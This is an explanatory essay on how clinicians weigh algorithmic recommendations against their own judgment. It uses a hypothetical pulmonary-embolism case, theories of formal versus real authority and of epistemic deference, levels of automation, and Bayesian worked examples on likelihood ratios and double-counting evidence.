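# How people weigh algorithmic recommendations while keeping the decision

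## What separates taking a system's advice from letting it decide?

An algorithmic recommendation is a diagnosis or course of action that a computer program proposes to a person who must decide. Doctors receive such recommendations about scans and drugs, judges about defendants, and caseworkers about families. Law, employers and professional custom mostly leave the final decision to the person, but it is hard to tell whether she is really the one making it. A doctor who studies a recommendation and agrees with it places the same order as a doctor who accepts it without thought, and the two patient records may look identical. Most of the argument and evidence on the subject comes from medicine.

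### Prediction, recommendation and decision

Three economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define prediction as the use of known information to generate new information. The new information may concern the future (will this patient bleed?) or the present (is this shadow a tumour?). They then place prediction inside a standard model of choice. A decision maker picks an action *x*, and its payoff *u(x, θ)* depends on a state of the world *θ* that she cannot observe. A prediction is a signal *s* that changes the probabilities she gives to each state, from *F(θ)* to *F(θ|s)*. She should take the action with the highest expected payoff:

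max over *x* of ∫ *u(x, θ)* d*F(θ|s)*

Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to spend time and effort working out *u*, what each outcome would be worth, and they call this work judgment. Textbooks usually treat *u* as known.

In one radiology example, a program reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. On those figures, an invasive examination is worth doing only if the gain from catching a cancer is more than about twice the harm of a needless procedure. Even more accurate percentages would not show the doctor how that gain compares with that harm.

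A recommendation names an action, so it contains a judgment about what outcomes are worth, whether a designer specified that judgment or the program learned it from past cases. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could make such judgments. Software that proposes treatments challenges that assumption, because "give the full dose" trades one harm against another. A decision settles which action is taken.

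Some software only makes a prediction, while other software also recommends what to do. A risk score combines a few facts about a patient into a probability or a category. The Goldman rule, for instance, uses clinical findings and an electrocardiogram to sort people with chest pain into low, moderate and high cardiac risk. Some scores also propose an action, and the terms used for them can obscure the difference. *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006) notes that people sometimes call prediction rules "decision rules", and that very few of these rules had undergone a formal analysis of their effect on patient care. An image classifier labels a picture, for example by marking a chest scan "embolism" or "no embolism". A large language model, which is trained on text and answers in prose, can produce a probability, a proposed treatment and an argument for it in one paragraph,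 and a hurried reader may not notice where the prediction ends and the recommendation starts.

### The embolism case

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a hypothetical patient whose treatment is open to reasonable disagreement. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's minor arteries.

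Untreated, acute pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30 percent of patients. The standard treatment is blood thinners such as heparin, which raise the risk of bleeding. Clots as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

The hospital has a fictional system called PE-TER, which Pozzi and colleagues made up because they knew of no existing system for the treatment decision. It can recommend close monitoring without the drug, a short course of anticoagulation, a full dose, or a stronger clot-dissolving treatment. In the story, it has been in routine use for more than five years and performs about as well as human clinicians. It recommends the full dose for this patient. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without the drug. The patient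 is stable and worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

How the two should settle their disagreement depends on the patient's autonomy as well as the doctor's. But we first need to ask what it would mean for Dr. Parker to decide at all.

### Four routes to the same prescription

Suppose the patient ends up on the full dose. Dr. Parker may have weighed the advice by reading the output, going back to the scan, asking how serious the old bleeding had been and talking to the patient before she was persuaded. Her order matches the recommendation, but the decision is still hers because the same deliberation could have led her to choose monitoring instead.

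She may instead have accepted the recommendation out of habit. PE-TER has given her little trouble for five years and the department is full, so she signs. She still has the right to choose monitoring, but the output determined the treatment, because she would also have signed for a short course if PE-TER had proposed one.

A hospital rule can produce the same prescription without any habit on Dr. Parker's part. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that employees may have to follow a system's recommendations even though they distrust it. Under a strict rule, Dr. Parker must write the prescription even if she is convinced that monitoring is better. The hospital made the decision for a whole class of patients when it adopted the rule, and the system's output determines what the rule requires for this one. The paper also describes a milder version, in which recommendations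 become defaults and staff must justify an override, meaning a decision that departs from the recommendation. How much of the decision this leaves to her depends on what the justification involves, since writing a line of free text is much easier than meeting with the head of department.

The last possibility is that the system sends the order to the pharmacy itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because permission to act directly changes the speed and reversibility of the consequences and removes a chance to review them beforehand. The chance to review an order matters for a patient who has bled before.

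Delegation is any arrangement in which a system's output determines what is done unless someone intervenes. The automatic order and the strict rule are both delegation. So is habitual acceptance, even though nobody agreed to delegate.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in organizations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. Shareholders have formal rights over a board but limited control of it, and the executives whose plans the board approves may in turn strongly influence the board.

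In their model a superior and a subordinate can each investigate a set of possible projects. With probability *E* the superior learns what the projects are worth and picks the best one for her, worth *B*. With probability 1 − *E* she learns nothing. If the subordinate has learned something, which happens with probability *e*, he proposes the project he likes best, and on average it brings her a fraction *α* of *B*. The fraction measures how far their interests agree. Looking into the matter costs her *g(E)*, so her expected payoff is

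*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*

When she is informed, she can overrule him, so she holds both formal and real authority. Otherwise, it is sensible for her to approve his proposal, since a project she picked blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority without formal authority, which happens in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of all cases. That share cannot exceed a tenth if she investigates successfully nine times in ten, but it can reach four fifths if she succeeds only two times in ten, even though her formal authority is the same in both cases.

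The formula also explains why people scrutinize good advice less. The gain from investigating a little more is (1 − *αe*)*B*. If the subordinate's proposals are worth half of *B* on average, extra effort can gain the decision-maker the other half, but if they are worth 95 percent of *B*, it can gain her only 5 percent. A doctor with a reliable system therefore has less reason to look for herself, and looking less is not laziness. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), describing a theoretical model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, compares this risk to falling asleep at the wheel.

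Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that move control down a hierarchy, including overload and urgent decisions. They also point to timing, giving the example of outside members of a thesis jury who do nothing until the thesis arrives and then have little choice but to accept it. A clinician who first thinks about a case after the recommendation is on her screen is in much the same position.

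The comparison with software is imperfect. A program has no career to advance, though the objective its developers chose may still differ from what the doctor wants for her patient. A more serious difference is that a subordinate in the model who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and propose no project, while many programs return an output for every patient, including patients unlike any in their training data. Approving a program's output without examining it is therefore riskier than the same habit in the model. Saying that a program has real authority is also shorthand for the influence of the people who selected the data and set the thresholds.

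A system can also control a decision through the options it lists. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI decision support and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. If PE-TER's screen listed three drug regimens but not monitoring without treatment, Dr. Parker would have to remember that option herself.

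### Levels of automation

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and their scale of automation became the standard reference. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made its ten-level form familiar. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 up it acts automatically, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

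Parasuraman and colleagues added that automation can be applied at four separate stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. PE-TER would rate high on analysis but does not carry out any action.

The table shows where the four routes to Dr. Parker's prescription fall on the scale, assuming that she enters the order by hand whenever a person enters it.

| Arrangement | Level | Formal authority | Real authority |
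|---|---|---|---|
| She weighs the advice | 4 | Clinician | Clinician |
| She accepts it by habit | 4 | Clinician | System |
| A strict rule obliges her to follow it | 4 | Hospital | Hospital, through the system's output |
| The system orders the drug | 6 or higher | Hospital, which permits the automatic order | System, unless someone steps in |

Three quite different arrangements get the same rating because the scale covers only the system's design, which doesn't include a doctor's habits or a hospital's rules. Parasuraman and colleagues knew that people grow complacent around automation, and they made complacency one of the criteria for judging a design. Complacency is therefore a possible consequence of a given level and doesn't change the level itself.

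People working at the same level can vary widely in how often they accept a system's advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an image classifier for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the classifier's positive flags at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans per radiologist per month nearly doubled. This resembles the overload in Aghion and Tirole's account, though diagnostic speed held steady and patient mortality did not change. The fall in rejections may be due to habit. It may equally be due to learning, if radiologists discovered that the flags they used to dismiss were often right. The rates alone are not enough to tell which. Some radiologists rejected half of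 the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

### A working test

Since neither the job description nor the software settles who decides, the test has to look at the particular decision. Did the person have the time and information to reach another view? Would a good contrary reason have changed the outcome? Can she state the grounds? (Courts and regulators have tests of their own for human involvement.)

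Time and information are the conditions most often proposed in the literature. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and genuinely override or escalate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds competence and a practical ability to refuse. These conditions concern a person's circumstances, and someone can have all of them without using any. For example, Dr. Parker could have a quiet afternoon and the full record open, and still sign without reading it.

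One way to tell whether Dr. Parker is taking the system's advice or letting it decide is to ask whether a good reason against the recommendation would change her order. Suppose the patient had a serious bleed last week, and this is recorded only in the referral letter. If she weighs the advice, she finds the letter and changes the order. If she signs by habit, she never reads it. If a strict rule binds her to the recommendation, the patient gets the drug even if she has read the letter. Pozzi and colleagues cite a related idea from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who tie meaningful human control to responsiveness to reasons. On this view, a person should override a system whose output does not reflect the relevant moral reasons of the people it affects. A doctor who rejects the recommendation because she dislikes computers also changes the outcome, but that is not a good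 reason, so she has not shown that reasons govern her decision.

It is hard to tell from agreement rates whether people are taking a system's advice or letting it decide. When the classifier in the radiology study found no embolism, the radiologists agreed 97 percent of the time, but each of them may have checked every scan or hardly any. Finding out would require looking at the cases where the scan or the record gave them a good reason to disagree.

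Stating the grounds is a matter of answerability, which means that others can ask for the reasons behind a decision and the person who made it can give them. If Dr. Parker chose monitoring, she could tell the patient that the clot is small, that the earlier bleeding makes the drug dangerous and that the patient's own worry counted. If she signed out of habit, she could say only that the system recommended the full dose. That might be a respectable reason if she knew how the system had performed in patients like this one, but an empty one if she did not. People can also make up reasons after acting without any, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that they made the decision themselves unless the unread letter would also have made a difference. The same doctor may make her own decisions early in a shift and rubber-stamp the system's recommendations later, even though her software and her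 rights have not changed.

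## How much should a more accurate system's verdict count against the clinician's own evidence?

We can tell whether Dr. Parker is the one deciding by asking whether a good reason to reject a program's recommendation would change her order, but we still need to know how good that reason has to be. If the program detects embolisms more reliably than she does, her own reading of the case may deserve little or no weight.

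Philosophers have studied a version of this problem with laypeople in place of doctors and experts in place of software. They call a source an epistemic authority for a person if it is much better placed than she is to find the truth about a subject. Deference means adopting a source's verdict because it comes from that source. Preemptionists hold that an authority's verdict should replace the person's own reasons. Defenders of the total-evidence view hold that she should weigh the verdict together with her own reasons.

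The dispute is about belief, so in medicine it covers whether a patient has a clot and how likely she is to bleed, but not how bad a bleed would be for her compared with an untreated clot. Accuracy about the facts gives no authority on that. To count as an authority, a source also has to be clearly more accurate than the clinician. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, says that someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. PE-TER, the fictional treatment system, performs about as well as human clinicians, so for an experienced doctor it is closer to a colleague than an authority. Suppose Dr. Parker's hospital also has a diagnostic program that is clearly better than she is at telling who has an embolism.

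### Preemptive reasons

The idea of a reason that replaces other reasons comes from the philosophy of law. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, quotes his test, which says that an authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a driver at a busy crossing has reason to avoid a collision, and she is more likely to avoid one by obeying the police officer than by judging the traffic herself. If she treated the officer's signal as one consideration among many, she would lose most of the benefit of having an officer there.

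*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) applies the idea to belief. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons". People should treat a source this way when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what it believes than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski says that even GPS navigation can be authoritative for her, but she accepts that authority in its most interesting sense involves trust between people, which a navigation system cannot offer.

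If the program's verdict replaces Dr. Parker's own reason, she may still remember that the shadow on the scan looked to her like a flaw in the image, but her belief would no longer rest on that. If she would have put the chance of a clot at 40 percent and the program's estimate is 70 percent, she moves to 70 rather than to a figure in between.

Keren agrees that authorities give preemptive reasons, but he thinks that authority over belief differs from authority over action in a way that Zagzebski overlooks. A law requiring everyone to drive on the left creates a new duty, but an expert cannot create evidence by speaking. If she had no good reason for her opinion, her listeners' reason for sharing it is misleading. A strict hospital rule that clinicians follow the software can give Dr. Parker a reason to write a prescription, but not a reason to believe that the patient has a clot.

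### The track-record argument

Raz, whom Jäger quotes, argues that if an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, I can lower my error rate to its level only by letting its judgment preempt mine altogether. That means giving my own reasons no weight at all, because each time I side with myself over the authority, I rely on the less accurate judge.

Suppose the program is right about 90 percent of patients and Dr. Parker about 80 percent, each answers only yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 patients, both are right about 72 and both are wrong about 2. They disagree about the other 26, where the program is right about 18 and she is right about 8. If she always follows the program, she gets 90 patients right. If she sticks to her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen without any insight into who is right, she gets 85.

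Half-measures of that kind do lower accuracy compared with always following the program, but the argument covers only policies that ignore what a particular disagreement is about. If Dr. Parker could identify 3 of the 8 patients about whom she is right and the program is wrong, and overrode it only for them, she would get 93 right. To override it sensibly, she needs reason to think she is more likely than not to be right this time. If she knows only that they disagree, her chance of being right is 8 in 26, or 31 percent.

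The same figures also count against preemption. Dr. Parker and the program agree about 74 patients and are right about 72 of them, or 97 percent. If she let the program's verdict replace her own reasons, she could be only 90 percent confident about these patients, because the program is right 90 percent of the time. The seven-point difference could matter if she were considering a drug that is dangerous for someone without a clot. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a doctor and a program that read the same scan tend to make some of the same mistakes.

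Keren raises a different objection to the track-record argument. Raz illustrated the argument with financial shares, which an investor can only sell or not sell. A believer can also suspend judgment, which guarantees that she avoids the worst outcome, a false belief. Keren concludes that in at least some disagreements with an expert, a believer does better to withhold judgment than to follow the expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can also believe, disbelieve or withhold judgment, so the best policy is to believe when the expert believes and withhold judgment when the expert does. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about gaining truth may reasonably withhold judgment more often.

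Her reply works for an expert who can admit that the evidence is inconclusive. A classifier that must label every scan "embolism" or "no embolism" has no way to indicate this, so a clinician who receives only the label has to judge for herself how uncertain it is. She can suspend judgment by ordering another test.

### Objections to replacing one's reasons

A less expert person may have a good reason that an authority has never considered. Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński eventually followed. He had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the plan. With a program, this is easier to find out, at least in part, because someone can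 look up which data it receives.

Jennifer Lackey raises the problem of bad authorities. A person who grew up among extremists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guide to the truth. If she then lets the leaders' opinions replace all her other reasons, she has no reasons left for correcting those opinions. Jäger answers that such leaders are not really authorities, since an authority must in fact be better placed to know, but he grants that this does not help anyone who has picked the wrong one. A hospital that relies on a vendor's poor validation study is in a similar position, because it sincerely takes the program for an authority. If its doctors then set aside every clinical finding that conflicts with the output, they lose the evidence that could expose the mistake. Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe preemptively,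 although she also denies that we should always add our own reasons to the authority's.

Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, focuses on cases where the authority agrees with you. A botanist on an Alpine hike tells you that the purple flowers in a meadow are Bavarian gentians. If you already had a decent reason to think so, preemption requires you to stop basing your belief on that reason and rely on the botanist alone. Dormandy finds this odd, because getting a better reason should not require you to give up a good one. She adds that Raz did not require this. His preemptive reasons exclude only reasons against doing what the authority directs, and he thought it better to refrain from killing because killing is wrong than merely because the law forbids it.

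Dormandy uses probability to argue that the old reason still counts. If the flowers are gentians, there should be evidence of that beyond the botanist's judgment, and an amateur who has read a little should be able to find some of it. An amateur who has both the expert's word and some of this evidence therefore has better support than one who has only the expert's word. Dormandy limits the claim to informed amateurs in fields that outsiders can partly understand. Experienced clinicians are far more than informed amateurs, so the claim should hold for them if it holds for anyone.

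Preemptionists reply that this counts the same evidence twice. If the botanist has already taken the shape of the petals into account, someone who adds the petals to the botanist's opinion is using them a second time. Jäger objects that "the expert believes this partly because of the petals" is a different reason from the petals themselves, and can add to the support they provide. That is true, but it shows only that the expert's opinion adds something to the petals. A doctor with a program's output needs to know whether her own finding adds anything to the output, and that depends on how fully the output already reflects it.

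Keren also appeals to trust to defend preemption. Parents who install cameras all over the house do not trust the babysitter, and in his view a person who keeps weighing her own evidence as a precaution does not trust the expert. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so we can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. He also asks when complete trust would be rational, a question that an analysis of what trust involves cannot settle.

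Replacing a student's reasons would often defeat the purpose of teaching. Jäger notes that a good teacher wants to show students where their reasoning goes wrong and where it is right. A junior doctor who replaced her own reasons with the program's verdict might diagnose more patients correctly this year but learn little about embolism.

### Preemption as a kind of defeat

The most careful defence of preemption treats it as a special case of undercutting defeat, which most philosophers already accept. An undercutting defeater removes the support that a piece of evidence gave to a belief without showing that the belief is false. If the laboratory calls to say that it mixed up two blood samples, Dr. Parker can no longer rely on her patient's result, but she has not learned that the patient is healthy. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's opinion typically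 works the same way. It gives the layperson reason to think that someone better at the task has already evaluated her evidence, so she should stop relying directly on her own evaluation of it.

On this version of the view, an authority's verdict defeats a person's own evidence only if the authority has evaluated that evidence. Jäger describes a case where an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann agree that she may use what she saw. They explain that her eyesight is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question is no longer within the astronomer's area of authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even if the layperson looked up and did see the comet, which is absurd. His objection to their explanation seems right, but both sides agree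 about what she should believe.

Thomas Grundmann also allows a layperson to reject an absurd verdict in some cases. *Preemptive Authority* argues that sounding outrageous is not enough reason to reject an expert judgment, since it can still be true. But a layperson can use evidence from outside the field. Jäger lists examples from Grundmann's work, including disagreement among authorities, logical mistakes, and conflict with what other disciplines have established. To take Zagzebski's example, a patient should stop deferring to a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day.

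### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to software. He calls the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons "AI preemptionism", and he thinks the old objections are stronger when the authority is a machine. A long record of success can make a system look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered their reasons. The system also shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal when a human expert is beyond her competence. Many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasons has none left.

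How well Lange's description fits depends partly on the program's design. A program that reports a probability can indicate uncertainty by giving 55 percent instead of 95, provided its figures match how often it is right. A program that prints only "embolism" fits the description much better.

His own proposal is a total-evidence view, on which the output contributes to the user's reasons and does not replace them. He turns it into a rule with four grounds for withholding deference:

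- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. For example, it was tested on adults and the patient is fourteen.
- There are signs of unreliability, such as systematic bias or recurring errors. Staff may have noticed that the program keeps missing clots on blurred scans.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, whether a person or another system.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a fact that appears only in a referral letter.

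If none of these applies, the user defers, and in the ordinary case that default seems to bring preemption back. Suppose that Dr. Parker finds no reason to withhold deference but still suspects, from the same scan, that there is no clot. Under Lange's rule her suspicion changes nothing, as it would under preemption. If she agrees with the program, deferring leaves her at the program's level of confidence, although her agreement should sometimes raise it, as it did from 90 to 97 percent in the earlier example. A rule that added up the evidence would use her opinion in both cases, even if her opinion rarely changed the verdict.

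The four exceptions also do not clearly separate Lange from careful preemptionists, since Grundmann also lets disagreement among authorities count, and Constantin and Grundmann's defence does not cover evidence that the authority never evaluated. But Lange does add a duty to keep checking. Dr. Parker cannot know whether she has a fact that the program missed unless she gathers her own facts and finds out what the program used. Lange hopes that this work will also stop experts from losing their skills, which is plausible but depends on busy people actually doing the checking.

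The rule also leaves open how much an exception should count, since either a decisive or a trivial new fact could trigger the fourth condition. Lange suggests that the user can then give the fact to the system and ask for a new assessment, or weigh her own reasoning against the system's conclusion. Probability theory provides the measure of each piece of evidence that this weighing requires.

### Can a program be an authority at all?

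One objection to comparing these systems with human experts is that, on some accounts, an epistemic authority must hold beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would rule out most or all software. Lange prefers functional accounts such as Rico Hauswald's, on which being in a superior position to provide reliable knowledge is enough. He argues that some systems already seem to function as authorities, and that this is a reason to reject accounts that require beliefs. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that systems have that role. Lange himself says that few current systems would easily qualify, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

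In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that a system can be an expert, however accurate its predictions. They hold that expertise requires a relation to understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and that AI systems have neither. In their view, a hybrid can become an expert and an authority if it consists of a person and a system that she has successfully made part of her own thinking. Any obligation to rely on superior knowledge would then be an obligation to rely on the pair, not on the program alone. Another objection is that doctors look for causes, while a program may have found only a statistical pattern, so they should treat it as an instrument rather than a colleague.

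Even if the case against machine expertise is correct, it doesn't settle how far an output should change a doctor's mind. A thermometer understands nothing about fever, but a reading of 40 degrees should still persuade her that the patient has one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the reading occurs in people with the condition than in people without it. Understanding still matters, because a human expert who understands embolism may notice that a patient is unusual and ask for more information, while a program without that ability will process the unusual patient like any other. The program's lack of understanding is therefore a good reason for a person to check whether the patient is like those for whom the output has proved accurate. If the patient is, it's a poor reason to discount the output.

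### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose Dr. Parker hears a patient's symptoms and puts the chance of an embolism at 10 percent. The program then gives a positive result. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of people who have an embolism, and its specificity is also 90 percent, meaning it clears 90 percent of people who don't. A positive result is therefore nine times as common among people with an embolism (90 percent) as among people without one (10 percent). This ratio is called the likelihood ratio of a positive result.

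Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 9, or 50 percent. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 100 have a clot, and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who don't, so half of the 180 flagged patients have a clot.

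Someone who hears that the program is "90 percent accurate" and adopts its verdict might believe that the patient has a 90 percent chance of having a clot. That would be right only if half of such patients had clots. A sensible preemptionist would avoid this mistake by adopting a probability for this patient rather than the label "embolism". But if the screen shows only the label, Dr. Parker has to use her own 10 percent to work out how likely a clot is.

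The calculation assumes that the program's errors are unrelated to the evidence behind that 10 percent. Suppose she based her estimate on the patient's fast heartbeat and chest pain, and the program uses the same symptoms. It will then wrongly flag healthy people with these symptoms more often than other healthy people. If it still flags 90 percent of the sick patients in this group but also 30 percent of the healthy ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 3. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. Among 1,000 such patients, the program flags 360, of whom 90 have a clot.

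Multiplying by 9 would have counted the heartbeat and the pain twice, once in her own estimate and again inside the output. The correct formula, with *D* for the disease, *E* for her evidence and *O* for the output, is

odds(*D* | *E*, *O*) = odds(*D* | *E*) × P(*O* | *D*, *E*) / P(*O* | not *D*, *E*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio among patients with the same evidence as this one, whereas validation studies usually report the ratio for everyone they tested. The ratio for these patients can also be higher than the published figure. If the program rarely gives false alarms in patients with these symptoms, a flag is stronger evidence than the published figure implies.

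| Patients like this one | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a clot after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output independent of her evidence | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Output partly repeats her evidence | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Few false alarms in this group | 90% | 3% | 30 | 77% |

These differences can change the treatment. If the chance of a clot is 50 percent, treating is worthwhile when the benefit to someone with a clot is greater than the harm to someone without one. At 25 percent, the benefit has to be more than three times the harm, and it may not be for a patient who bleeds easily.

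Dr. Parker will rarely know the exact ratio for patients like hers. But she can find out whether the program uses the symptoms she has already considered, and if it does, she should change her estimate less than its published accuracy suggests. A hospital could estimate the ratio better by checking its own records for how often the program gives false alarms among patients with the same symptoms.

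### When the two views agree

A program that reports a probability makes it possible to say exactly when a doctor's own evidence adds nothing. Let *I* be all the information the program used and *q* the probability it reports. Suppose that *q* is the correct probability of disease given *I*, and that *I* contains everything Dr. Parker knows about the patient, so that her evidence *E* is part of *I*. Learning *E* on top of *I* then changes nothing:

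P(*D* | *I*, *E*) = P(*D* | *I*) = *q*

She doesn't see *I*, only the number *q*. But every body of information that could have produced *q*, and that fits what she knows, gives the same probability of disease. Averaging over all of them therefore gives *q* again:

P(*D* | *q*, *E*) = *q*

Dr. Parker should adopt *q* under both preemption and the total-evidence view, since adding her evidence doesn't change the probability. Dormandy accepts a case of this sort. She says that if you learned your reason from the authority, the authority's opinion already carries the full force of that reason. Dormandy's argument about what a belief should rest on would remain, but it wouldn't change the probability Dr. Parker gives.

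A program can have a good record on average and still not meet the condition. Forecasters call a program calibrated if, for example, 20 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 20 percent chance of a clot turn out to have one. Suppose half of those patients had recent surgery, which isn't in the program's data, and 35 percent of the surgery patients have a clot, compared with 5 percent of the others. The average is 20 percent, so the program is calibrated, but its figure is wrong for every patient in the group. A doctor who knows that a patient had surgery should estimate 35 percent.

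A program may also receive a fact without using it well. Even when given the whole record, it may have learned to ignore one of the fields, or it may treat a missing entry as a normal result. Access to the notes therefore does not establish that *q* reflects what is in them. Conversely, a program may pick up a fact indirectly. If its input includes a drug that doctors prescribe only after surgery, adding the surgery itself may hardly change the result.

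In practice, the dispute between preemption and the total-evidence view matters less than what information the clinician has that the program lacks. She may know something about the patient, such as a symptom that nobody recorded, or about the program, for example that the hospital changed its scanner last month. The patient's fear of blood thinners is a reason to hesitate over treatment, but it is not evidence against a clot, so it should not lower the estimated probability of one.

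### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of such private knowledge in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, his 1954 book on whether clinicians or formulas predict better. A formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to rely on the formula, even if it has an excellent record, because its variables do not include broken legs.

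The broken-leg example is persuasive because the leg is such strong evidence. Suppose the formula gives a 90 percent chance that the man goes to the cinema, or odds of 9 to 1. If a freshly broken leg is a thousand times rarer among people who go than among people who stay at home, his chance of going drops below 1 percent. Suppose instead that he only sounded tired on the telephone, and that this is half as common among people who go. The odds then fall to 4.5 to 1, and he still has an 82 percent chance of going. The formula includes neither fact, and both would count as novel evidence under Lange's fourth condition, but only the broken leg reverses the prediction.

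In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula treat too many facts as exceptions like the broken leg. One cause is that real exceptions are rare, but almost every patient has some unusual detail that a doctor could mistake for one.

In the earlier example, the program diagnoses about 90 percent of patients correctly and the doctor about 80 percent. Suppose that for 2 patients out of 100 she knows a decisive fact that the program lacks, and she corrects both errors. Suppose she also wrongly suspects an exception in one in five of the other patients, about 20 people, and uses her own judgment for them. Accuracy for those 20 falls from 90 percent to 80 percent, so she loses about 2 correct diagnoses, which cancels the gain from her two corrections. If she wrongly suspected exceptions twice as often, she would do worse than if she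 had never overridden the program.

Double counting adds to the problem. An old bleed can feel like special knowledge because Dr. Parker heard about it from the patient, even if it was already in the program's data. Vivid facts also seem like stronger evidence than they are. A doctor who once lost a patient to a bleed may treat any mention of bleeding as decisive.

Experience often fails to correct these errors, because it can be hard to tell from the outcome whether an override was right. Most people with an embolism survive even without treatment. If Dr. Parker wrongly overrides a positive result and sends the patient home, the patient will probably live, and she may never learn that there was a clot. She will remember the case as one in which she knew better than the program. But she will know about any of the program's mistakes that she catches.

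She can guard against this by writing down her own estimate before she looks at the output, which makes it harder to adjust the evidence afterwards to fit a conclusion. When she thinks she has found an exception, she can check whether the program already uses that fact, and ask how much more common it is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. It also helps to imagine the same fact pointing the other way. If she would have dismissed a slightly fast pulse when the program found no clot, a slightly slow one is a poor reason to reject a positive result. (How people in fact weigh advice, including how often they miss real exceptions, is a matter for experiments.)

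The same questions apply when Dr. Parker weighs the risk of treatment. If PE-TER already took the patient's old bleed into account in recommending the full dose, she should not count it again by lowering her confidence in the recommendation, though she may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The recent bleed mentioned only in the referral letter would be a real broken leg. It could make the drug far more dangerous for this patient than for anyone in the program's data, and a long record of success with other patients would be no reason to ignore it.

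## Which reasons can a system give that a clinician can assess and pass on?

A clinician and a system may each have facts that the other lacks. Seeing the facts that the system used could give the clinician a good reason to change her mind. Suppose PE-TER recommends the full dose for Dr. Parker's patient and shows that an ultrasound last month found a clot in the left leg. Dr. Parker had missed the report. She opens it, confirms that it belongs to this patient, and knows that it matters because a clot in the leg can break loose and travel to the lungs. She can explain this to the patient, and the clot would be a reason for treatment even without PE-TER.

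A reason is shareable if a professional can check it and offer it to a colleague or patient as her own. The ultrasound report is shareable, but "Full dose, confidence 92 percent" is not, because it gives her nothing about the patient to check. A track record is harder to classify. If PE-TER has done well with patients like this one, Dr. Parker can read the validation study and tell the patient the results. That is a reason to trust PE-TER, but it doesn't explain why the drug would be better for this patient than monitoring. The main dispute in the literature is whether a good track record is enough.

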